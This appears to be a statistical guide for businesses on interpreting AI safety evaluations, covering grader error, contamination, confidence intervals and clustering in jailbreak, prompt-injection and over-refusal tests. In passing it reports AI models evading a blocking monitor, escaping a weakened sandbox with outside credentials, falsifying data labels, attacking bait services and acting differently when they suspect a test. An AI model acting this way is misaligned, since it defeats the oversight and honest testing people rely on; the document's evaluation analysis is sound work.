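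Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, since many of the "successes" may have been proper answers to acceptable questions. Models also answered between 31% and 52% of all 160 prompts without any jailbreak attempt. Rates that high could mean either that the models were unsafe or that the prompts weren't harmful.

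Suppose a share m of the "harmful" prompts is really acceptable, the model answers all of those, and it fails on a share f of the truly harmful ones. The reported failure rate will be

m + (1 − m)f.

If m is 20% and f is 5%, the measured rate is 24%. A model that wrongly refused all the acceptable requests would score 4%, so mislabelled prompts can make a model that over-refuses look safer.

An integrator can check the labels with fairly little effort by asking two people who know the subject to label 50 of the prompts without seeing the tester's labels. If they often disagree with the tester, the rate isn't measuring what its name suggests. If the prompts are private, the provider may still be willing to share its labelling rules and a few examples from each category.

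### Prompts the model has already seen

Once a benchmark is public, a developer may train on its prompts, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that contain them. If a model has learned to handle 30% of the prompts perfectly and fails on 10% of the rest, its measured failure rate will be 7%, even though its failure rate on new prompts is 10%.

Comparing dates can sometimes show that a model did not train on a benchmark's prompts. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025, a year before Weidener and colleagues produced RefusalBench. Newer models could have trained on its 141 main prompts, which are public. Weidener and colleagues kept their 15 clearly dangerous prompts private and published only hashes, digital fingerprints that let anyone who obtains a prompt verify it.

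Old public benchmarks can also become less useful without any leak. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, the public test of health answers, is approaching the point where differences between top models mostly reflect noise in the test, and recommends the newer version for clinicians instead.

A private test can lose some of its independence if the developer uses it to guide training. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts containing images, and reduced the problem in later training. It added the category on controlled substances partly to drive improvements. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a high score in that category will then partly reflect work on the weaknesses the test revealed.

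OpenAI built one of Astra's tests after training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on it. In the test, a second model blocked a command from the agent and told it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI could have used the test to train its next model, so a buyer should ask for assurance that it did not.

### Models that suspect a test

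A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It had already found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

Suppose 40% of test cases look like tests to a model, and it fails 1% of those but 5% of the others. The provider will publish a failure rate of 3.4%, but the rate in use will be 5% if customers' requests never look like tests. For benign requests, the published refusal rate could instead be too high, if the model refuses questions that look like tests but that it would normally answer.

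We can't easily tell how much a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected a particular result. In more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic gave models a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment they weren't supposed to leave. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2's rate might be lower partly because it recognised the set-up as a test. But Opus 5.5, which voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2, had a rate of 3.3%, so a model evidently doesn't need to be unusually suspicious to get a low rate.

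Counts of voiced suspicion may also be too low. OpenAI checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that the model is thinking about how it will be graded. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's card to stress that this check measures only what the model puts into words. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can, so a fall in voiced suspicion wouldn't prove that the model had become less suspicious.

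The integrator can make its own tests look more like real work. With its customers' permission, it could take real invoices, replace the account numbers with realistic fake ones and hide instructions in some of them, rather than invent an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly 1,000 euros. After launch, staff should check a random sample of live cases for errors. If the error rate is 3% in live cases but was 1% in the test, the integrator should plan for 3% and find out which kinds of request its test left out.

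## Check how far the grader can be trusted

Both the staff who check live cases and the rule, classifier or language model that marks a provider's test will miss some errors and flag some correct answers. These two kinds of mistake rarely cancel out, and when a behaviour is rare, wrongly flagged answers can account for most of the published rate.

### Four kinds of grader

The table shows where each kind of grader tends to go wrong in a jailbreak or hallucination test.

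| Grader | How it decides | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Looks for set phrases, such as "I can't help with that" | Harmful answers that open with an apology | Refusals in unfamiliar words, and gibberish |
| Trained classifier | Applies patterns from labelled examples | Topics, languages and styles that the examples left out | Harmless text on an alarming subject |
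| Language model with a rubric (written marking instructions) | Reads the response and applies the rubric | Confident falsehoods that it can't check | Answers that sound harmful but would help nobody do harm |
| Human panel | Reads the response, then votes or discusses | Errors outside the reviewers' expertise | Borderline answers that the reviewers dislike |

A keyword rule usually counts an attack as successful unless it finds a refusal phrase, so it tends to report too many successes. *PandaGuard* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, tested such a rule against several language models as graders. The rule gave significantly higher attack success rates in every harm category and for every attack and defence. Its agreement with the language models, measured by kappa, was only 0.071 to 0.126, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

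Rules work much better on actions than on text. The integrator can find out whether the invoice assistant paid a forger by comparing the test ledger with a list of the forgers' accounts, and this check will hardly ever be wrong.

Trained classifiers can also disagree widely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) collected 12 million responses from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and ran two safety classifiers on all of them. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as jailbroken, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. Only 0.12% of the responses were flagged by both, so HarmBench's classifier agreed with fewer than 3 in 100 of Granite Guardian's flags. A provider could have published either 4.4% or 0.3% as the jailbreak rate for the same model, prompts and responses.

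Language models agree with one another more than they agree with keyword rules, but *PandaGuard* found only moderate agreement among them, even with identical instructions. Testers sometimes take a majority vote, as RefusalBench did with three models. If each of three graders is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

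### What system cards say about their graders

Recent system cards give more detail on what graders look for than on how often graders are wrong. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra explains that responses in the multi-turn jailbreak test score worse if they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. The card's sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks do not name a grader or give its error rates. The card includes 95% confidence intervals for the static jailbreak test, but if OpenAI calculated them in the usual way, from the number of prompts, they don't account for grader errors.

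Anthropic's summary of its harmlessness results for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The summary doesn't describe the grader. A difference that small could come from the model or from inconsistent grading of the two models' answers, so a buyer should check the detailed chapters for a description of the grader and any test of its accuracy.

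Anthropic did describe a check for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. According to the model's card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, looking for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and other signs that the tested model was holding back. A researcher followed up the transcripts it flagged. This would catch Sonnet's false positives, but to estimate how many cases it missed, the researcher would have had to read some of the transcripts it passed. Sonnet was also grading models from its own family.

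Some judgements have no simple right answer. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken people 15 working days without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A reader would need to know how much the individual graders' estimates differed before treating this as a near-doubling.

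### How grader errors change a rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-cases that it flags by mistake. If α is the true rate of the behaviour, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

expected R = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term is the real cases that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for α gives the true rate that a published figure implies:

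α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a provider publishes a failure rate of 2% and its grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, the true rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 responses, about 112 would be real failures. The grader would catch 101 of those and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,888, so nearly half of the 200 published failures would be grader errors.

With an FPR of 0.02, the grader would report the same 2% even if the model never failed. With an FPR of 0.03, the formula gives a negative failure rate, so either the error rates are wrong or chance has lowered the number of flags.

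The table shows the true rates that a published 2% could stand for.

| Grader's FPR | True rate if TPR is 0.90 | True rate if TPR is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

A buyer therefore can't assume that grader error makes a published failure rate too high. A grader that never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of failures would turn a true failure rate of 3.3% into a published rate of 2%.

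The direction of the bias depends on how common the behaviour is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the errors balance at only one true rate, which in this notation is

FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

The grader overstates failure rates below that point and understates those above it. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, the point is about 9%, so the grader would overstate a 1% failure rate and understate a 50% one. If a provider cuts failures from 50% to 1%, the measured fall will therefore be smaller than the real one.

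### Why false positives matter most when failures are rare

When only 1% of responses are failures, the grader sees 99 non-failures for every failure, so a change in its false positive rate affects the measured rate 99 times as much as an equal change in its true positive rate. Lowering the true positive rate from 0.90 to 0.80 would reduce the measured rate by 0.1 percentage points, while raising the false positive rate from 0.01 to 0.11 would increase it by 9.9 points.

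*Escaping Alignment* shows the effect on real data. On the 20 prompts where the model was hardest to jailbreak, an audit found that almost all of the successes reported by Granite Guardian were false. These false alarms made up about 1.4% of the responses to those prompts, so making the model safer would not have brought the measured rate much below that.

Measuring a very low rate requires an extremely accurate grader. OpenAI forecast that its grader would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 production turns with GPT-5.6 Sol as harassment. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would mark about 10 per 100,000 even if none of the turns contained harassment. OpenAI's grader must make slightly fewer false alarms than that, because the forecast is below 10, but they could still account for a large part of the 8.6.

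Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If one false alarm is enough to count a goal as achieved, and the grader's errors are independent, the share of goals it wrongly counts after k failed attempts is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ.

With a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who failed all 15 attempts at each goal would still be credited with success on about 14% of goals. With 200 attempts, the figure would be about 87%. A provider that reports the worst result over many attempts should therefore have a person check the successes the grader reports, or at least the first one for each goal. This is usually practical because reviewers can skip the attempts the grader marked as failures, although they will miss any real successes among them.

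### Why "90% agreement with humans" is not enough

Providers and researchers often support a grader by saying how often it agrees with people. Agreement combines both kinds of error:

agreement = TPR × α + (1 − FPR) × (1 − α).

If the true failure rate is 1%, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time but reports a failure rate of 0%. A grader that catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of all responses also agrees 99% of the time, but it reports 2%. A grader with a TPR of 90% and a true negative rate (TNR, or 1 − FPR) of 90% agrees 90% of the time and reports 10.8%.

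The sample behind an agreement figure may also contain a far higher proportion of failures than the provider's test. A balanced sample of 200 responses has 100 harmless ones, so an FPR of 1% would produce about one false alarm on average. The reviewers could easily see none or two, so they couldn't tell whether the FPR was low enough to support a 2% failure rate.

Totals are even less informative than agreement. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares human reviewers with GPT-4o on 300 responses in ten languages. The reviewers called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as closely consistent. If GPT-4o flagged the same 136 and another 14, the two agreed on 286 responses. But if all 150 responses GPT-4o flagged were ones the humans called safe, the totals would be the same and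 the two would have agreed on only 14. The actual number is probably much nearer to 286, but a reader can't calculate a TPR or an FPR from these totals.

A buyer should ask for four counts from the human check: real cases the grader flagged, real cases it missed, non-cases it flagged, and non-cases it passed. The buyer can then calculate both error rates and see how many responses each is based on.

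### When a grader treats two models differently

A grader with the same error rates on every model would usually at least rank the models correctly. If its error rates differ between models, the ranking can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

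Only one pair of error rates for each system fits these figures:

| | True rate | Grader's TPR | Grader's FPR | Accuracy | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The grader misses more successful attacks on A and raises more false alarms on B. A buyer can't detect this from the grader's accuracy, which is equal on both systems. If only 1% of attacks on each system succeeded, the same error rates would produce measured success rates of about 17% for A and 31% for B.

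A grader can make more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that a keyword rule and GPT-4 both often misclassified a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. Such mistakes were rare on other models.

An answer's length may also affect its grade. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, measured attack success fell as outputs got longer. They think this could be because graders make different errors on long and short texts. An integrator that compares a model that gives short answers with one that gives long answers should therefore have people check answers of similar length from each.

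The style of an attack can also cause grading errors. Some jailbreaks add strings of meaningless characters to a request, which may make the model produce confused text that a grader counts as compliance, so the attack looks more effective than it is. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text, so they filtered those out.

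Graders can also disagree more in one language than in another. In the multilingual study, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 both graded about 3,150 responses from Meta's Llama 3 8B. They marked nearly the same number of English responses as unsafe (9 and 8), but GPT-4o marked 34 Korean responses as unsafe and Haiku marked 49. Across all ten languages, GPT-4o marked 417 and Haiku 478. A provider that switched from GPT-4o to Haiku would therefore report about 15% more unsafe responses from the same model, although the paper calls the difference minor because it is about 2% of all responses.

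Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, directly measured differences between models for graders of factual answers. Two language models graded the answers that Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test of academic knowledge. Fiedler summarised each grader's quality as Youden's J (TPR − FPR), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

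| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large's J of 0.09 had a confidence interval that included zero, so its verdicts on those answers may have been no better than chance. An integrator can't assume that a grader that works on arithmetic questions will also work on tax law questions.

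Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favour their own outputs. Fiedler's figures don't show clearly whether this extends to models in the same family. Gemma 4 graded Gemma 3's biology answers less well than Qwen's, but so did Mistral Large, which is related to neither. J also doesn't distinguish leniency from harshness. A buyer who compares an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one should still prefer a grader from a third company, or human-checked results from both.

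### Correcting a rate with human labels

If human reviewers label some of the responses, a tester can estimate the grader's error rates and correct the published figure. The reviewers should work without seeing the grader's verdicts, which might influence them. The tester then counts how many real cases and non-cases the grader flagged, and puts the resulting TPR and FPR into the formula for α. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests.

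The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the test has a limited number of responses, and so does the human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues combine both in one confidence interval. With n test responses, m₁ human-labelled real cases and m₀ human-labelled non-cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

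The three terms in the square brackets come from the test, the non-cases and the real cases. The denominator is J squared, so a poor grader magnifies all three. If the terms stay the same, the variance is about nine times as large at a J of 0.3 as at a J of 0.9.

Suppose the integrator's grader flags 100 of 5,000 responses, or 2%. In a separate human-labelled sample, it catches 90 of 100 real failures and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless responses. The corrected rate is 1.1%, and the method of Lee and colleagues, which includes an adjustment for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.9%. An interval based only on the 5,000 test responses would run from about 1.6% to 2.4%, which looks much more precise but excludes the corrected rate.

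Most of the uncertainty here comes from estimating the FPR from only 10 false alarms in 1,000 harmless responses. Even with unlimited test responses, the interval would be about 0.3% to 1.8%. Labelling 4,000 harmless responses instead, and finding 40 false alarms, would narrow it to about 0.6% to 1.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with around ten labelled responses of each kind to work out which kind to label more of. For a rare behaviour, a pilot this small will provide little information about an FPR near 1%, but the formula already shows that most of the labelling effort should go to harmless responses.

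Finding 100 real failures is harder when only about one response in 100 is a failure, so the integrator may prefer to have staff review all 100 responses that the grader flagged and a random sample of the 4,900 it passed. If they confirm 50 of the flags and find one failure among 500 passed responses, the estimate is 50 + 4,900/500, or about 60 failures in 5,000 responses (1.2%). The one missed failure adds almost ten to the estimate, so a larger sample of passed responses would make the estimate more precise.

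*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make the estimate more precise. Fiedler writes the version called PPI++ as

corrected rate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate in the test − grader's rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose reviewers find failures in 1.2% of a labelled sample, and the grader flags 2.3% of that sample but 2.0% of the full test. The sample seems to have a slightly higher failure rate than the full test, so PPI++ lowers the human rate. If λ, the weight given to the grader, is 0.5, PPI++ subtracts half of the 0.3-point difference, which gives 1.05%. PPI++ chooses λ to reduce the variance, and it can give less weight to a grader that predicts the human labels poorly. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better with poor graders than the Rogan–Gladen correction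 did.

### When the correction fails

Both methods need human labels that suit the model and the requests in question, but the Rogan–Gladen correction can use labels from a sample with a different share of failures, as long as the grader's TPR and FPR stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is then still unbiased, while prediction-powered inference may be biased. Fiedler's biology results show that the TPR and FPR can change when the answers come from another model.

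Providers have a reason to make the assumption anyway, because they can then label one model's answers and reuse the grader's error rates for the next. Suppose the old and new versions of the invoice assistant both fail 1% of the time, and the grader's TPR is 0.90 for each. Its FPR is 1% on the old version but 2% on the new one, which writes in a different style. The measured failure rate will be about 1.9% for the old version and 2.9% for the new one. If the integrator corrects both with the old FPR, it will get 1.0% and 2.1% and wrongly conclude that the upgrade has doubled the failure rate.

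Fiedler found even worse errors. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the more accurate of two models was the less accurate one. In simulations where J differed greatly between the models, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw grades. Raw grades can also rank models wrongly. In maths, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's grades showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

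Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the J values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the tester shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. If it includes zero, using the same rates may still be wrong, because a small sample can hide a real difference. When J is low, switching to another formula is seldom enough, and the tester should get a better grader or use more human labels.

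Human labels contain errors too, but the correction treats them as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers don't disagree, or that a rule agreed in advance settles their disagreements. For a rare behaviour, the choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 responses, both mark 5 as failures, and exactly one of them marks another 20. They agree on 98% of the responses, but the failure rate is 0.5% if both must mark a response as a failure and 2.5% if one is enough. The grader's measured FPR will also change, because a flag on one of the 20 disputed responses is a false alarm under the first rule and correct under the second.

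The integrator should read the disputed responses and find out whether the reviewers made mistakes or understood the definition differently, because more labels from the same reviewers won't resolve the disagreement. If one reviewer counts every partial answer about forged invoices as harmful and the other counts only usable instructions, they are measuring different behaviours. The integrator then has to decide which behaviour its customers care about, write that into the rubric, and have both reviewers label the sample again.

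## Work out what the sample size supports

Even if the integrator has matched the configuration, collected realistic invoices and got its reviewers to agree, a second test on fresh invoices would still give a slightly different rate, because chance affects which invoices are in the sample. The likely size of the difference depends mainly on the number of cases, N, and on whether those cases are independent.

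### What a confidence interval covers

A tester calculates a 95% confidence interval from the sample. If the tester repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The most common method is the normal approximation:

R ± 1.96 × √( R(1 − R)/N ).

If the assistant misreads 20 of 1,000 invoices, the rate is 2% and the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the margin would take four times as many invoices.

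The "true value" here is only the rate that the same test would approach with unlimited prompts of the same kind. The interval therefore does not account for unrepresentative prompts or later changes to the system. It also does not account for the grader's mistakes unless the tester includes them, as Lee and colleagues do.

A rate with a narrow interval may still be weak evidence about a model, as a test in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs, which gives an interval of about 0.11% to 0.27%. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, in about half of samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence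 about Astra's alignment either way. Another 10,000 runs would have narrowed the interval but not changed that conclusion.

### Three intervals for a rare behaviour

The normal approximation works badly when a test finds only a few cases of the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives an over-refusal rate of 0.08% with a margin of ±0.09%. The interval therefore starts at −0.01%, but a refusal rate can't be negative.

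Anthropic doesn't give N for that result. Three refusals in 3,750 responses would produce the same figures under the normal approximation, so we can use these invented counts to compare three methods. The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate over many repeats of the test, if that rate were 0.08%.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 refusals in 3,750 | How often it would contain a true rate of 0.08% |
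|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.01% to 0.17% | About 80% |
| Wilson | 0.03% to 0.23% | About 97% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.02% to 0.23% | About 99% |

The normal approximation calculates the margin from the observed rate, so a test that happens to find no refusals, or only one, gets a margin that is far too small. Wilson's interval instead contains every possible true rate p for which

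|R − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/N ).

The margin now depends on p, so it doesn't shrink to zero when R is close to zero. The exact interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a rate p only if a true rate of p would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but often makes the interval wider than necessary.

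Readers will notice the negative lower end and ignore it. The upper end is more likely to mislead them, because 0.17% looks plausible but is too low. An integrator that planned for at most 17 wrong refusals in 10,000 requests should have planned for up to 23.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. For rare behaviours, even a few thousand cases may not be enough, as the example shows. A rough check is to count failures and successes, and use Wilson or the exact method if either count is below about ten.

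Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 still contains impossible intervals, which extend below 0% or above 100%. It reports an over-refusal rate of 0.12% ± 0.15% for Claude Fable 5 on child safety questions in Claude.ai, and a score of 99% ± 2% for Opus 5 on child safety conversations.

### Which results come with N and an interval

The two companies often publish either the number of cases or an interval, but not both.

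| Result | Number of cases | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, single harmful and benign requests | Not given with the results | ± figure, no confidence level |
| Opus 5, single election requests | 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts | None |
| Opus 5, election conversations | 12 scenarios, 10 conversations each | ± figure, no confidence level |
| Opus 5, malicious requests in Claude Code | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | None |
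| Opus 5, browser prompt injection | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | None |
| Astra, static jailbreak test | Not given in the description | 95% |
| Astra, unintended outcomes in workplace tasks | Not given | None |
| Astra, simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | 54,218 tasks | None, but OpenAI gives the counts |

Counts are more useful than an interval, since a reader who has the counts can calculate an interval by any method. Going the other way takes some guesswork. If a ± figure comes from the normal approximation at 95% confidence, then

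N ≈ 3.84 × R(1 − R) / margin².

Opus 5's harmless response rate of 96.34% ± 0.16% would then be based on about 53,000 responses. It handled 69% of suicide and self-harm conversations appropriately, with a margin of ±9 points, which implies a sample of only about 100 conversations. The two results appear in the same chapter, but the second is far less certain.

OpenAI sometimes reports the result of a significance test without the figures behind it. For example, it says that Astra's lower score on hateful image requests is "not statistically significant". A reader can't tell from this how large a decline the test could have detected.

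### What zero failures show

When a test finds no failures, the normal approximation gives a margin of zero. This may be why Anthropic's child safety table lists a margin of ±0.05% for Sonnet 5's 99.95% but none for Opus 5's 100%.

That card's most striking zero is for browser use. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 scenarios using auto mode, a set of safeguards that scans what the model reads and blocks dangerous actions. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario, and none succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the 0% and the 129 scenarios and noted that the result depends on auto mode, but it didn't say how high the true rate could be.

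To find out, suppose an attacker with ten attempts would succeed in a share p of all scenarios of this kind. If the scenarios are independent, the probability of seeing no success in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, there would still be a 27% chance of a clean result in 129 scenarios. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

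The test therefore supports the claim that such an attacker would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios. This bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval would run from 0% to 2.8%, so a buyer comparing two bounds should check that both are one-sided or both are two-sided.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of trials without a failure that a tester needs to support a claim that the rate is below p:

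n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column shows how many trials the tester needs if exactly one of them fails.

| Claimed upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
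| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | About 474,000 |

The integrator could run 299 forged invoices in an afternoon, or 2,995 if it automates the test. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 realistic forgeries that all differ in ways that matter, which is more than a small company could write or check. A provider that claims a rate this low should therefore be able to cite a very large test, or a simulation on real traffic like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5.6 Sol.

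A rate of zero means little without the number of cases tested. Gray Swan attacked Opus 5's cyber safeguards with 150 attempts per task and completed none of the tasks, but Anthropic's account of the test omits the number of tasks. OpenAI reports 0.0% for Astra in several categories of its workplace test, also without the number of tasks. One of these categories is service disruption, where Astra's rate was 0.0% without the confirmation policy and 0.3% with it. If the 0.3% was a single failure, OpenAI ran roughly 290 to 400 such tasks. Zero failures in that many tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so the policy may not have increased the failure rate.

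Astra never attacked the two services that OpenAI had planted as bait in a set of very hard hacking tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real-world settings. An upper bound on that rate wouldn't establish this either, because it would apply only to similar bait in similar tasks.

### When N overstates the evidence

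The browser test had 1,290 attempts, and treating them as independent would lower the upper bound from 2.3% to 0.23%. That lower bound would apply to the success rate per attempt. It would hold only if ten attempts in one scenario were as informative as single attempts in ten scenarios, which they rarely are. The 129 scenarios may overlap too. If they were variations on 30 basic designs, and all variations on a design gave the same result, the bound would rise to 9.5%.

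This matters in Opus 5's computer-use test, where all the successes hit one of the 14 scenarios. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent would put the success rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%. But the exact interval for 1 scenario out of 14 runs from 0.2% to 34%, so an attacker might be able to break anywhere from one in 500 similar scenarios to one in three.

Statisticians call a group of related cases a cluster. If each cluster has m cases, the effective sample size is roughly

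N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With ρ at 0, every case counts in full. With ρ at 1, each cluster counts as a single case.

Testers create clusters when they write prompts from a template, translate one prompt into seven languages, or run the same prompt several times. Opus 5 refused 0.17% of benign election requests on the API. One refusal in the 300 prompts would be 0.33%, so the figure is probably one refusal in 600 responses, with Anthropic running every prompt once with thinking and once without. Messages within a conversation also form a cluster, so a test that scores 1,000 messages from 50 conversations may have an effective sample size much closer to 50 than to 1,000.

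According to the card, Anthropic's test of election conversations used 12 scenarios with ten conversations each. Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 91% of the 120 conversations in Claude.ai, with a margin of ±5 points. The normal approximation for 120 independent conversations gives ±5.1 points. The margins for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the API also fit this formula, so Anthropic appears to have treated the conversations as independent even though they came from only 12 scenarios.

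Anthropic doesn't report the results for each scenario. Suppose the model failed in 11 of the 120 conversations, seven of them in one scenario and four in another. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the failure rate in each scenario: 70%, 40%, and 0% in the other ten. The average is 9.2%.
2. Square each scenario's distance from the average and add the squares. This gives 0.549.
3. Divide by G(G − 1), where G is the number of scenarios, and take the square root: √(0.549/132) = 0.065.

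The clustered standard error is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if the conversations were independent. With only 12 scenarios, the multiplier should be 2.20 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about ±14 points rather than ±5. The effective sample is about 20 conversations. The interval would run past 100%, so 12 scenarios are probably too few for this approximation.

Whether to use the wider margin depends on what the buyer wants to know. A buyer who cares only about those 12 scenarios learns more from every extra conversation, and the clustered calculation would make the margin too wide. A buyer who wants to predict how the model will handle other kinds of election request needs more scenarios, and running each of the 12 another hundred times would hardly help.

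Anthropic researcher Evan Miller recommended clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and found that they were more than three times as large as unclustered ones on some popular tests.

Anthropic sometimes publishes enough for a reader to spot the problem. Its page about browser defences has a chart in which each bar represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, and the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The chart may therefore rest on only a few dozen environments. With improved safeguards, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1.9% against Sonnet 4.5. One or two environments could easily account for that difference.

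### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A buyer choosing between two models needs an interval for the difference between their rates. If the models faced separate sets of prompts, the margin for the difference is

√( margin₁² + margin₂² ).

On suicide and self-harm conversations through the API, Opus 5 scored 69% ± 9 points and Opus 4.8 scored 61% ± 10. The 8-point difference has a margin of about 13, so it could be due to chance, and Anthropic reasonably calls the two models comparable. Opus 5 scored 90% ± 9 in Claude.ai, and that 21-point improvement over its API score is well outside the margin.

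Testers usually give both models the same prompts, however, and then this formula tends to make the margin too wide. Hard prompts tend to trip up both models, and these shared failures cancel out in the difference. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the first model fails, and c the number on which only the second fails. The difference between the rates is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

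√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N.

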